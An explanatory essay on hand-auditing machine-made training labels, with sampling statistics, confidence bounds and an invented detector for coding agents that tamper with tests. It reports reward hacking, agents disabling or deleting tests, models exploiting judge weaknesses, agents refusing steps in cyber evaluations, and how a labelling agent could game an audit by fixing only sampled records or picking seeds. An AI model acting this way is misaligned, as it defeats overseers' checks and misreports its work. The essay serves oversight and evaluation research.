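# Auditing machine-made training labels by hand, and when the result should stop an autonomous pipeline

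## Machine-made training labels and how they go wrong

A training label is the answer attached to an example that a machine-learning model learns from, such as "spam" for an email or "correct" for a solution to an equation. People used to supply most labels, but programs now supply many of them because a single training set can hold hundreds of thousands of records, more than most teams can read. In an audit, a person reads a random sample of these labels, counts the mistakes, and uses the count to decide whether training should go ahead. Audits are most needed when an agent, a language-model system that chooses and carries out steps by itself, runs the whole process from raw data to trained model, because the model can then be trained without anyone having read a single label.

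A candidate is an item that such a pipeline has collected and may use as a training example. The labeller is whatever assigns the label, and a machine label is one that it assigns without a person reading the item. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so these rewards also work as labels.

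### Four kinds of labeller

The simplest labeller is a fixed rule. For mathematics, a rule extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. Rules are cheap and repeatable, but they respond to form. A key that reads "3 hours" can lead a rule to reject "180 minutes", an example from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, who tested three popular rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, yet the rules rejected on average 14% of the correct answers. (The verdicts that served as the truth in this comparison came from another model, GPT-4o, which the authors had compared with human judgement on 1,000 items and found in close agreement.)

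A language model can also act as a judge, taking an item and a written definition and returning a verdict. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 173,561 records of a coding model at work, mostly in this way. For 136,900 of them, a GPT-5.4 judge received the programming problem, the original and final tests, the finished code and the results of running it, and chose one of eight categories. A rule marked the other 36,661 as negative because the code had failed the visible tests and the test files were unchanged. The judge's definition may also be partly machine-made. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one model expanded a short description of each behaviour into a full rubric, people revised the rubric after spot checks, and a second model then acted as a sceptical verifier of flagged cases.

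Model judges handle unexpected formats better than rules do, but they tend to err by accepting wrong answers, whereas rules tend to err by rejecting right ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model judge had a wrongful-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a wrongful-rejection rate of 16.2%, compared with zero and 10.4% for the rule. There are exceptions, such as a specialised scoring model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

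For computer code, the usual labeller is a test suite, which runs the program and compares its output with what the tests expect. Passing shows only that the program works on the cases tested. Gupta and Joshi report that 15.3% of one group of model-written programs passed the original tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong, so the extended tests were also faulty. When language models wrote tests to fill gaps of this kind, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. The survey concludes that whether a labeller errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it, not only on its type.

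An agent that finds and labels candidates itself may use all of these methods, choosing among them as it goes. *LABELING COPILOT* (2025) describes such a system for images, with tools for discovering, synthesising and annotating data. If a search turns up few examples of some class, the agent can generate artificial ones and annotate those. Labels in the finished set may therefore have quite different origins, which a single quality figure for the whole set does not show.

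### The pipeline and the missing reader

A typical pipeline collects candidates, labels them, filters out those that look unusable, trains a model on the rest, and evaluates the result. When the annotators were people, someone read each item during labelling, and people often read the data again during filtering. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, describe the recommended practice: annotators work in batches, experts inspect part of each batch, and the project corrects its guidelines or repeats the batch if the inspection goes badly. They add that many projects inspect a small and arbitrary number of labels, or none.

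*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an untuned language model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no training data. No person intervened. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small model at writing Python. The agent found a dataset online, wrote a filter to drop examples resembling the benchmark's questions, began training on 203,178 examples, ran out of time, and started again with 20,000. A last round used up to 30,000 examples, and the score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The condensed log of this run includes a keyword filter and several scores, but no step where the agent or a person reads examples to check whether they are right.

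Automatic gates in such pipelines check for things other than wrong labels. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) let coding agents select training data over more than 500 rounds. Before each round of training, a program checked the data's format, size, and overlap with the evaluation questions. A wrong label passes all three checks. Fewer than ten rounds crashed for reasons internal to the experiment, so people had little reason to open the files during normal operation.

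People often lack the time to read and label each case by hand. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a team with too few annotators to label all its cases. The team turned subject experts' guidance into a program, confirmed the program with the experts, and ran it over the historical data. This is a sensible way to save labor, but the experts vouched for the program's logic rather than its labels, and a rule that looks right on paper may still mislabel records that its writers did not foresee.

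The final evaluation may not reveal errors in the training labels. If the same labeller also labelled the test items, a high score shows that the model has learned to agree with the labeller, even where the labeller is wrong.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has 50,000 records of coding agents at work, each containing the agent's commands, file edits and test results. The company wants a detector for runs in which a coding agent tampered with the tests, meaning it changed or disabled them so that faulty code would pass. It gives the job to another agent, which scans the records and flags 2,000 as "tampered with the tests". That agent is about to train the detector with the flagged records as positive examples and the other 48,000 as negative ones, but no person has read any of the records.

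The company and its numbers are invented, but closely related tasks appear in the literature. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used three automatic labellers to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the check instead of doing the task. The first was a rule that flagged any edit to a test file, the second was a set of tests hidden from the coding agents, and the third was a model judge.

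Deciding whether a label is wrong requires a definition of what would make it right. For example, a coding agent might delete one failing test while another test still fails, so that its attempt at tampering gains nothing. Jiang and colleagues count such a record as positive if the label stands for the attempt and as negative if it stands for a successful exploit, and they publish both versions. The reference label is the one an audit treats as correct, usually a careful human judgement under a written definition. The error rate is the share of machine labels in a stated group that differ from the reference label.

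### Direction, pattern and place

A false positive is a candidate that the labeller wrongly marked as an example. In six of the runs that Gabor and colleagues studied, Google's Gemini deleted the testing script even though its solution was correct, apparently from a trained habit of tidying up. The edit rule flags all six. Gabor and colleagues classify them as other misaligned behaviour rather than reward hacking, and they would be false positives by the invented company's definition, since no faulty code passed.

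A missed positive is a true example that the labeller rejected or overlooked. For example, three solutions by Claude Code in the same study passed even the held-out tests, although they relied on a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Missed positives can be numerous. Jiang and colleagues gained 8,413 positives, about a quarter of all the positives in the final dataset, when they also applied their model judge to records that an initial screening had not selected.

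Two standard measures correspond to these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true examples, and recall is the share of true examples that the labeller flagged. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) used a model to judge whether coding agents had warned their users of malicious behaviour. In a random sample of 192 records, the model flagged 20. People confirmed 17 of these, rejected 3, and found 3 that the model had missed, so precision and recall were both 17/20, or 0.85. The model and the people each counted 20 warnings because the errors cancelled out. The paper cites this match as a sign that the judge is unbiased, though one sample is weak evidence for that. The cancellation also doesn't help with training, because a model trained on these labels would still learn from six wrong ones.

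In the invented case, suppose that 300 of the 2,000 flags are wrong and that 480 of the 48,000 unflagged records (1%) do show tampering. Precision is then 1,700/2,000, or 85%, and recall is 1,700/2,180, or 78%. An auditor who read only the flagged records would find the 300 wrong flags but miss the 480 unflagged cases of tampering. The 300 wrong flags make up 15% of the flagged records but only 0.6% of the clean ones, and the RLVR literature generally uses clean records as the denominator when it gives a false-positive rate. The error rate over all 50,000 records is 1.6%, which looks excellent but is a poor guide to the quality of the 2,000 flagged records, from which the detector will learn what tampering looks like.

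Errors also differ in pattern. Random errors lie scattered across the items without a common cause, as when a judge whose output varies from run to run gives different verdicts on the same ambiguous record. Systematic errors share a cause and recur on the same kind of item. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, show one at a very small scale. A model scored ten students' goals from 0 to 2 for how specific they were. It disagreed with the expert on seven, and each time its score was one point too high. In at least one case the model's written reasons showed that it had also given credit for goals being measurable and actionable, which the experts treated as separate qualities. Gupta and Joshi add the consequence for training: a model can learn to trigger an error that depends on some property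 of its answers, and it cannot do this with a random one. (Usage varies. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, call an error systematic when it comes from ambiguity in the task itself.)

Systematic errors tend to be concentrated in a slice, a part of the data made in one way, for example from one source by one prompt and one model. If 250 of the 2,000 flagged records came from a coding agent that cleans up after itself, and 240 of the 300 false positives were among them, 96% of the flags in that slice would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the other 1,750 and 15% overall.

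### From factory inspection to autonomous pipelines

Industry has long judged large quantities of goods from samples. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) worked out how a buyer could accept or refuse a batch of goods after inspecting part of it. In 1943 Dodge published a plan for goods that leave a production line one after another, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes. The inspector checks every unit until a fixed number in a row have no defects, then checks only a fraction, and goes back to checking every unit as soon as a defect appears. Klie and colleagues, who trace acceptance sampling to Dodge, believe they were the first to study it for data annotation.

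Machine learning researchers were slow to start auditing labels by hand, partly because they tended to trust well-known datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten of the most widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers looked at each one selected for review. The workers confirmed an average of 51% as errors, which put the error rate at 3.3% across the ten sets and near 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged. The errors were mainly systematic, and datasets collected with more automation generally had more of them.

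From about 2023, researchers began using language models as annotators. In a review of that work, Xu and colleagues find that the models match or outdo paid crowdworkers on many fairly objective tasks but do less well on subjective ones, and that they have known biases, such as a preference for longer options. People adopted model annotators faster than they verified them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had started to monitor its evaluations with language models but had no reference labels to test the monitors against. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is a collection of manually reviewed agent transcripts. By 2026 agents were running the whole pipeline, as in the experiments of Rank and of Kang. *RSI-Prime* (2026) goes further and trains agents to train models, using records of earlier experiments as training material.

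There are three main views of what should happen before the invented detector goes into training. The first is that a person should read a random sample of the labels, since reading even a modest number can put a confidence bound (a statistical limit) on the true error rate. The second is that the company should train straight away, because models often learn well from imperfect labels and a trial run may be more informative than a sample. The third is that other models should do most of the checking, and people should check only the cases where those models disagree.

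Much of the dispute is about how much damage label errors do, and whether one model can catch another's mistakes when both may share them. Human checks can also fail because readers tire, disagree and misread. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which result should stop the pipeline. If someone tells the agent about the tidying-up records and it replies that it has fixed them, the company still has to decide what would count as evidence of the repair.

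## The case for checking labels by hand before training

Suppose someone at the invented company spends an hour reading 30 of the 2,000 flagged records, chosen at random. Of the 2,000, 240 (12%) were wrongly flagged as tampering when a coding agent had only tidied up after itself. The chance that the sample includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.88³⁰, or 98%, and the chance that it includes at least two is 89%. One such error could be a fluke, but two would make most readers look for more. Because training has not started, the company can still change the labelling instructions and relabel the data.

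People who favor checking labels by hand before training argue that labeling errors take little effort to find then and are hard to find later. If nobody reads the records, the detector learns to treat tidying up as tampering, and an evaluation that uses labels from the same agent will probably not reveal the error.

### Errors that scores do not show

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Researchers have used it since 2015 to train and test document classifiers, and the best reported accuracy is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had seven students read every page against written criteria, which took about two years, and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. For 3.8% of the pages, a different category was plainly correct, so a classifier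 that was always right could score at most about 96%, and a model can reach 98.8% only by reproducing many of the errors.

Models can learn these errors because they follow the same pattern in the training and test portions. Of the pages that the reviewers moved out of the "letter" category, 84% belonged in "memo". The collection also contains a placeholder page reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", which belongs in no category. Of 494 pages with that kind of notice, 375 had the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them classified all 54 of the placeholder pages in the test portion as advertisements, including 11 that had other labels.

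The original labels probably came from library staff rather than a program. They still resemble machine labels that nobody has read, because the categories had no written definition. When Larson and Leach repaired the labels along with the collection's other defects, such as near-copies of test pages in the training portion, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher. The gain was modest and came from several repairs at once, so it is weak evidence of how much harm the wrong labels did. The case is better evidence that a high score does not rule out such harm.

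A mistake in data handling can have the same effect. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) examined DetectRL, a dataset for detectors of machine-written text. In one evaluation set, 336 of 1,008 records labelled as human writing, a third, contained machine text. The matching training set had the same defect in 10,847 of 32,574 records, also a third. The source texts were correct, but someone mixed them up when dividing them into training and evaluation files.

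Hand checks have found even higher error rates where a rule assigned the labels. Datasets for training models to find security vulnerabilities often start from a commit (a recorded change to a program) that fixed a vulnerability and label the functions it changed as vulnerable. But a fix can also change the functions that call the faulty one, the tests, and unrelated code, as *VulValidate* (2026) points out. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in 39 of those from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Of the 81 papers on vulnerability detection that the study surveyed, 53 had used BigVul, Devign or another dataset, ReVeal. Checking a hundred of BigVul's positive labels by hand before training would have shown that most of them were wrong.

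### Fixing the definition and the file

An audit starts with a written definition of a correct label, because without one two careful readers can count different things as errors. Three hand checks of BigVul found very different shares of correct labels: 25% in *DiverseVul* (2023), 39% in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, and 54.3% in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023). Small samples explain some of the spread, but the definitions also differed. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* accepted a label if the code was functionally relevant to the reported vulnerability. *DiverseVul* required the vulnerability to be in the function itself and recognisable from that function alone.

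The invented company's definition has to settle how to treat failed attempts and whether correcting a faulty test counts as tampering. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), writing about extracting data from medical records in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, call a written definition like this a concept sheet. It gives the detailed meaning of each item and its allowed values, and keeps the meaning from drifting over a long project.

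Writing a good definition requires reading some records first. Larson and Leach read 16,000 pages to learn what each category contained before judging whether any page belonged there. On a more practical scale, hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) recommends reading and taking notes on 30 to 50 traces (records of what an AI system did) before asking a model to help group the failures. The audit's count should exclude these pilot records because the reader has shaped the definition around them.

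Next, someone freezes the label file by saving a copy that the agent cannot edit and recording its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if any character in the file changes. If the agent relabels records after the sample is drawn, the count no longer describes the current labels. The frozen file must also be the one that the training program will read. In DetectRL, for example, an audit of the source texts would have found nothing wrong.

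### Drawing the sample

A program that draws a random sample starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed and file always give the same sample. A person should choose the seed, for instance by rolling dice, after freezing the file. An agent that knows the seed beforehand can work out which records the auditor will read and correct only those. An agent that chooses the seed can try several until the sample looks clean. An agent asked to prepare a readable sample might also bias it by accident, by leaving out records that are very long or fail to load, and those could easily have the worst labels. The auditor should check that the sample they receive includes every record drawn.

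Flagged and unflagged records need separate samples. A single random draw of 400 from the company's 50,000 records would contain only about 16 flagged ones, too few to estimate precision well. The auditor draws 100 of the 2,000 flagged records and 300 of the 48,000 unflagged ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other bodies, also recommends reviewing cases that an automatic scanner did not flag. In its worked example, AI agents had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and reading the transcripts showed that some had declined to carry out key steps. A keyword search found a few of these refusals, and further reading turned up others that contained none of the obvious keywords.

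Within each group, the auditor can also sample by slice, so that a small source gets enough readings, and then weight the results by each slice's share of the group. Suppose the auditor reads 50 of the 250 flagged records that come from the agent with the tidying habit and finds 48 wrong, then reads 50 of the other 1,750 and finds 2 wrong. Half of the 100 labels are wrong, but the tidying agent supplied only an eighth of the flagged group, so the weighted estimate of the group's error rate is 0.125 × 96% + 0.875 × 4%, or 15.5%.

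The usual formulas also assume that the auditor draws each item independently. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences or images rather than the individual labels in them, which tend to be right or wrong together. Similarly, ten records from each of ten software projects are usually less informative than a hundred records drawn separately, because records from one project often share the same fault.

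### Reading the records

The reader should work from the coding agent's commands, file edits and test results rather than the labelling agent's summary. Patterson and colleagues warn that language models can produce fluent, plausible content that is not in the source, and that people often notice it only when they compare the two. For example, a summary stating that "the agent deleted a failing test" looks equally convincing whether or not the test was failing.

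Patterson and colleagues also describe a drawback of reading the full source. If annotators have more information than the finished system will have, their labels set a standard that the system cannot meet. For example, an auditor might recognise tampering only from a later message by the project's owner. The label would be correct, but a detector given only commands and edits could not learn it. A short note beside the verdict is enough to distinguish such cases from labelling errors.

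The reader should also judge each record before seeing the machine label, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. If the flagged records are in a separate pile, the reader can infer their labels even when the label column is hidden. The simplest solution is to shuffle all 400 records into one list and remove the labelling agent's verdicts and reasons. Dubois and colleagues recommend both blind reading and a random order.

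Some records will remain unclear even after careful reading. Larson and Leach's annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure". A few cases stayed ambiguous, so the paper gives the error rate both without them (10.5%) and with them (11.5%). Reporting both rates is better than forcing a verdict on each case, because it shows how much the result depends on the borderline ones.

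The person checking the labels notes the cause of each error in a few words. *DiverseVul* identified three causes of wrong "vulnerable" labels: the vulnerability was spread over several functions, the function changed only to fit the repair (by passing a new parameter, for instance), or the change was irrelevant, such as altered spacing. A filter could remove the spacing changes, but it would not correct labels for vulnerabilities spread over several functions. Patterson and colleagues call systematic errors the most productive to work on, because one correction removes many of them. The guide on hamel.dev advises against leaving this analysis to a model, which may spot the obvious causes but miss errors that occur only in a particular workflow.

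Finding out why labels are wrong can lead to much more accurate labelling. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports a manual check of samples from several datasets. In those whose labels nobody had verified by hand, only 25% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. For the paper's new automatic labelling method, the figure was 86%.

Fang and colleagues advise keeping hand-labelled records strictly out of prompts and training data. If an auditor responds to a fault by pasting the misjudged records into the labeller's instructions as examples, agreement improves on those records, and the auditor can no longer use them to tell whether the other labels have improved.

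### From counts to bounds

The audit report should state how many records the reader examined in each group, how many labels were wrong or unclear, and how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the sample's. For the last of these, Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval of the type that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a sample of $n$ records contains $k$ errors, the lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ of the 95% interval solve

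$$P(X \ge k;\, p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k;\, p_U) = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of errors in $n$ random draws. For 18 errors in 100 records, the lower limit is 11%. If the true error rate were 11%, only one sample in 40 would contain 18 errors or more. The upper limit is 27%, and at that rate only one sample in 40 would contain 18 or fewer. Intervals made in this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples.

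Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal curve, which works badly for rates near zero. For 3 errors in 300 records, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a negative error rate is impossible. For no errors, it has zero width, which wrongly implies that the labels are certain to be perfect. Klie and colleagues also adjust the exact method because an auditor never reads the same record twice. The adjustment matters mainly when the sample exceeds about a tenth of the group. Here the sample is 5% of the flagged records and less than 1% of the unflagged ones, so the ordinary binomial calculation is close enough and gives a slightly wider interval than necessary.

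When a sample contains no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper bound. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ random labels are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A hundred correct labels in a row therefore put the 95% upper bound near 3%, and three hundred put it near 1%. Twenty still leave room for an error rate of 14%. (This bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval with no errors is closer to 3.7/n, so a report should state which one it uses.)

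| Records read | 95% interval if 18% are wrong | 95% upper bound if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6% to 31.4% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 11.0% to 27.0% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 12.9% to 24.0% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 14.4% to 22.1% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 15.7% to 20.5% | 0.3% |

Halving the width of the interval in the middle column takes four times as many records, so Klie and colleagues consider samples of up to about 300 imprecise. They note that with a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 has a margin of about four points either way. That imprecision matters if the aim is to publish an accurate error rate. But the company first needs to know whether something is badly wrong, and a lower limit of 11% is enough to tell.

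### The first audit of the invented labels

The reader finds that 18 of the 100 flagged records are not tampering, and that 3 of the 300 unflagged records are tampering. The estimated precision of the flags is 82%. If between 11% and 27% of all 2,000 flags are wrong, that is 220 to 540 records.

The estimated rate of missed positives is 1%, with an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. Across 48,000 records, that is an estimated 480 missed cases, with a range from about 100 to 1,400. Each missed case in the sample represents 160 in the file. The unflagged sample has to be the larger one because a small sample could easily contain no missed positives. With a true rate of 1%, a sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of 300.

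Combining the two results gives an estimate of recall. The flagged group contains about 1,640 true cases and the unflagged group about 480, so recall is about 77% (1,640/2,120). It could be as low as 51% using the worst ends of both intervals, or as high as 95% using the best ends. This range relies on both intervals holding at once, which is guaranteed in at least 90% of repetitions, not 95%. The company therefore can't tell whether its agent found nearly all the tampering or about half of it. If the answer matters, the next step is to read more unflagged records.

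Because the example is invented, we know that the true figures are 15% for wrong flags and 1% for tampering among the unflagged records. Both figures lie inside the intervals, although the sample overstated the first by three points.

An audit of only the flagged records would not have found the missed cases, which make up almost a quarter of the estimated total. The missed cases might also share a pattern. Suppose that in two of the three missed records, the coding agent disabled tests in a configuration file without changing the test files. Two records are too few to establish how common this is, but they would show that the labelling agent can overlook it.

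### Random and targeted samples

The natural next step is to search all 48,000 unflagged records for edits to configuration files and read the matches. This is a targeted sample, which selects records because they are likely to be mislabeled. It finds errors faster than random reading, but its error rate applies only to the records selected.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sample on the same labels in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*. A skill is a package of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular task, and they studied how developers change published skills for their own use. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 1,220 records of these changes, choosing from 46 patterns and often giving a record several labels. Two authors then checked 293 records drawn at random, as well as all 35 records with at least one label that the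 agent had marked as low confidence. Ten records were in both groups, so they checked 318 in total.

On the random sample, the readers added 136 labels that the agent had omitted and removed 30 that it should not have given. That corresponds to a precision of 95.9% and a recall of 83.9%, so the agent's main fault was leaving labels out. On the 25 additional low-confidence records, the readers removed 25 labels and added only 2. Anyone who read only those records would have concluded that the agent labelled too freely and might have told it to be stricter, which would probably have made the omissions worse. The low-confidence records were still worth reading, since 31 of their 38 doubtful labels were unsupported.

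Because the readers could see the agent's labels and reasons while they worked, Wu and colleagues describe the precision as an upper bound rather than an independent estimate. The recall may also be too high, because a reader who starts from the agent's list can miss what the agent missed.

A targeted sample can make a dataset look much worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. It is not training data, but its tests label solutions as correct or incorrect. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a targeted sample of 138 problems. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-examined any that an engineer flagged. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the sample. In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required a particular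 implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not asked for, and the other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found 59.4% of them flawed. Tests that reject correct solutions make problems harder to solve, so this selection concentrates faulty tests, and the 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 problems in the benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed by OpenAI's standard. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that about 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. Its estimate rests partly on extending an error pattern from hard problems to somewhat easier ones, and Epoch AI noted that the result depends on how strictly one judges. The two organisations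 probably differed on when an awkward problem counts as invalid. Reviewing a random sample of the 500 under one definition would resolve more of this disagreement than another review of the hard problems.

The same thing happens with photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent mistakes were on images that the study's checks had flagged as mislabelled.

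### The cost of reading

The usual objection is that hand checks are too slow for pipelines that produce labels by the hundred thousand. But the amount of reading hardly depends on how many labels there are. Wu and colleagues chose their sample size with Cochran's formula, which for a margin of five points at 95% confidence starts from

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384$$

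and then adjusts for the size $N$ of the group, using $n = n_0 / (1 + (n_0 - 1)/N)$. For 1,220 records the answer is 293. For 48,000 it is 382, and for five million it is 385. (A margin of five points would be far too wide for the company's unflagged records, where the whole rate is about 1%, but a tighter margin depends just as little on the size of a large group.)

How long 400 records take depends on the material, so the following times are assumptions, not measurements. At one minute each, the audit takes just under seven hours. At three minutes it takes 20 hours, and at ten minutes, which is realistic for a long coding session, it takes 67. So "an hour or two" is a fair description of a first look at 30 to 60 records, which can reveal a common fault, but not of the full audit with its bounds. A first look can save the rest of the work, though. If it exposes the tidying error, the company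 can repair the labelling before anyone reads the other records. (Rules for stopping early without spoiling the statistics belong with the question of when an audit should halt a project.)

The labels in RVL-CDIP have been checked both by sample and in full, so the two results can be compared. In 2023, Larson and colleagues read 16,000 training pages, one in twenty, and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. The later review of every page put the equivalent figure for the training portion at 9.0%. An estimate within one percentage point of the true rate is accurate enough for most decisions about training.

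The objection is stronger where an auditor cannot judge an item by looking at it. To confirm that a function is vulnerable, the auditor may have to make it fail, for instance with a fuzz target, a small program that feeds the code a stream of unusual inputs. Writing one typically takes several hours, according to documentation from Google's OSS-Fuzz project cited in *VulValidate*, which gives such effort as one reason earlier audits often covered only 50 to 100 functions per dataset. At four hours each, a hundred functions would occupy one person for ten weeks. A team in that position has to accept a smaller sample with wider bounds, or a weaker test of correctness.

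### What a sample can miss

A fault that affects a share $p$ of the records appears at least once in a sample of $n$ with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. If 48 of the 48,000 unflagged records (0.1%) contain a rare and serious kind of tampering, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one. A random sample can also miss a small slice. If one faulty prompt produced 20 of the 2,000 flagged records, a random sample of 100 would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. Sampling by slice solves this only for slices the auditor has thought to separate. To find rare faults, an auditor needs a targeted search, which requires some idea of what to look for.

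Reviewers can see some patterns only after reading many documents. Press releases in RVL-CDIP appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and Larson and Leach noticed that they were more common under "presentation" only after going through large numbers of both. They suggest that missing such patterns may be one reason the error estimate from their earlier sample was too low, by more than sampling error alone would explain. Another possible reason is that people who review a whole category see more of its borderline cases. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for errors that reviewers fail to recognise.

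Before releasing SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. The 82 flawed problems found in 2026 had all passed that review.

An audit also applies only to the file the sample came from. In the post reporting those flaws, OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation after a review found flaws in roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

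## The case for training on imperfect labels

The invented company could skip the audit and train the detector on the labels it already has. About 98.4% of the 50,000 labels are right, so this is less risky than it sounds. People who favour training first make four claims. Errors that follow no pattern push the model in different directions and mostly cancel out. A large set of labels with some errors can train a better model than a small set of clean ones. A team that knows roughly how often its labeller errs can correct for the errors during training. Finally, a short training run takes a few hours of computer time and shows how well the model does the job, whereas a person could spend 67 hours reading 400 long coding records and learn only the error rate.

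Much of the recent evidence comes from RLVR, where researchers can corrupt the rewards on purpose and measure what happens to the model.

### Why random errors cancel out

Consider a check that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Let $a$ be its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $b$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average, and a right one earns $1-b$. If $R$ is the true reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $\tilde R$ is the reward that the check gives, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the average observed reward as

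$$E[\tilde R \mid R] = a + (1-a-b)\,R.$$

Right answers receive $1-a-b$ more reward on average than wrong ones. This gap is positive when $a+b$ is below 1, so training that raises the observed reward should also raise the true reward.

Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong answers ($a = 0.1$) and rejects 20% of correct ones ($b = 0.2$). A model that answers 30% of questions correctly then has an average observed reward of 0.31, and a model that answers 60% correctly has one of 0.52, so a real improvement of 30 points appears as 21. A smaller difference is harder to distinguish from luck, but more data makes up for that. The number of answers needed to tell the two models apart grows roughly as $1/(1-a-b)^2$, which here means about twice as many as with a perfect check. If machine labels cost a hundredth as much as careful human ones, twice as many still cost only a fiftieth as much. At $a+b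 = 0.9$ the factor is 100, and the machine labels would cost about as much as the human ones.

The same reasoning applies to the company's detector. Its labelling agent wrongly flags 0.6% of the clean records and misses 22% of the tampered ones, so $a+b$ is about 0.23. If the errors were random, a detector trained on these labels would still rank the records correctly by their probability of tampering. Only the cut-off would need adjusting, because the agent would flag about half of the records that have a 64% chance of tampering.

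All of this assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same for every item, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The tidying records break this assumption. Suppose the labelling agent flagged all 250 records in which the tidying coding agent deleted a test file, and only 10 of them were real tampering. Among those records $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the flag carries no information. The rates for the whole file still look harmless, but a detector that can recognise this coding agent's habits will learn to flag them.

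In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to trigger such errors, which raises $a$ during training. Cai and colleagues cite findings that some model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues use the formula to undo the errors. Their "backward" correction replaces each observed reward with

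$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. On average, a right answer then counts as exactly 1 and a wrong one as exactly 0. The drawback is that when $a+b$ is close to 1, dividing by the tiny denominator magnifies every chance fluctuation.

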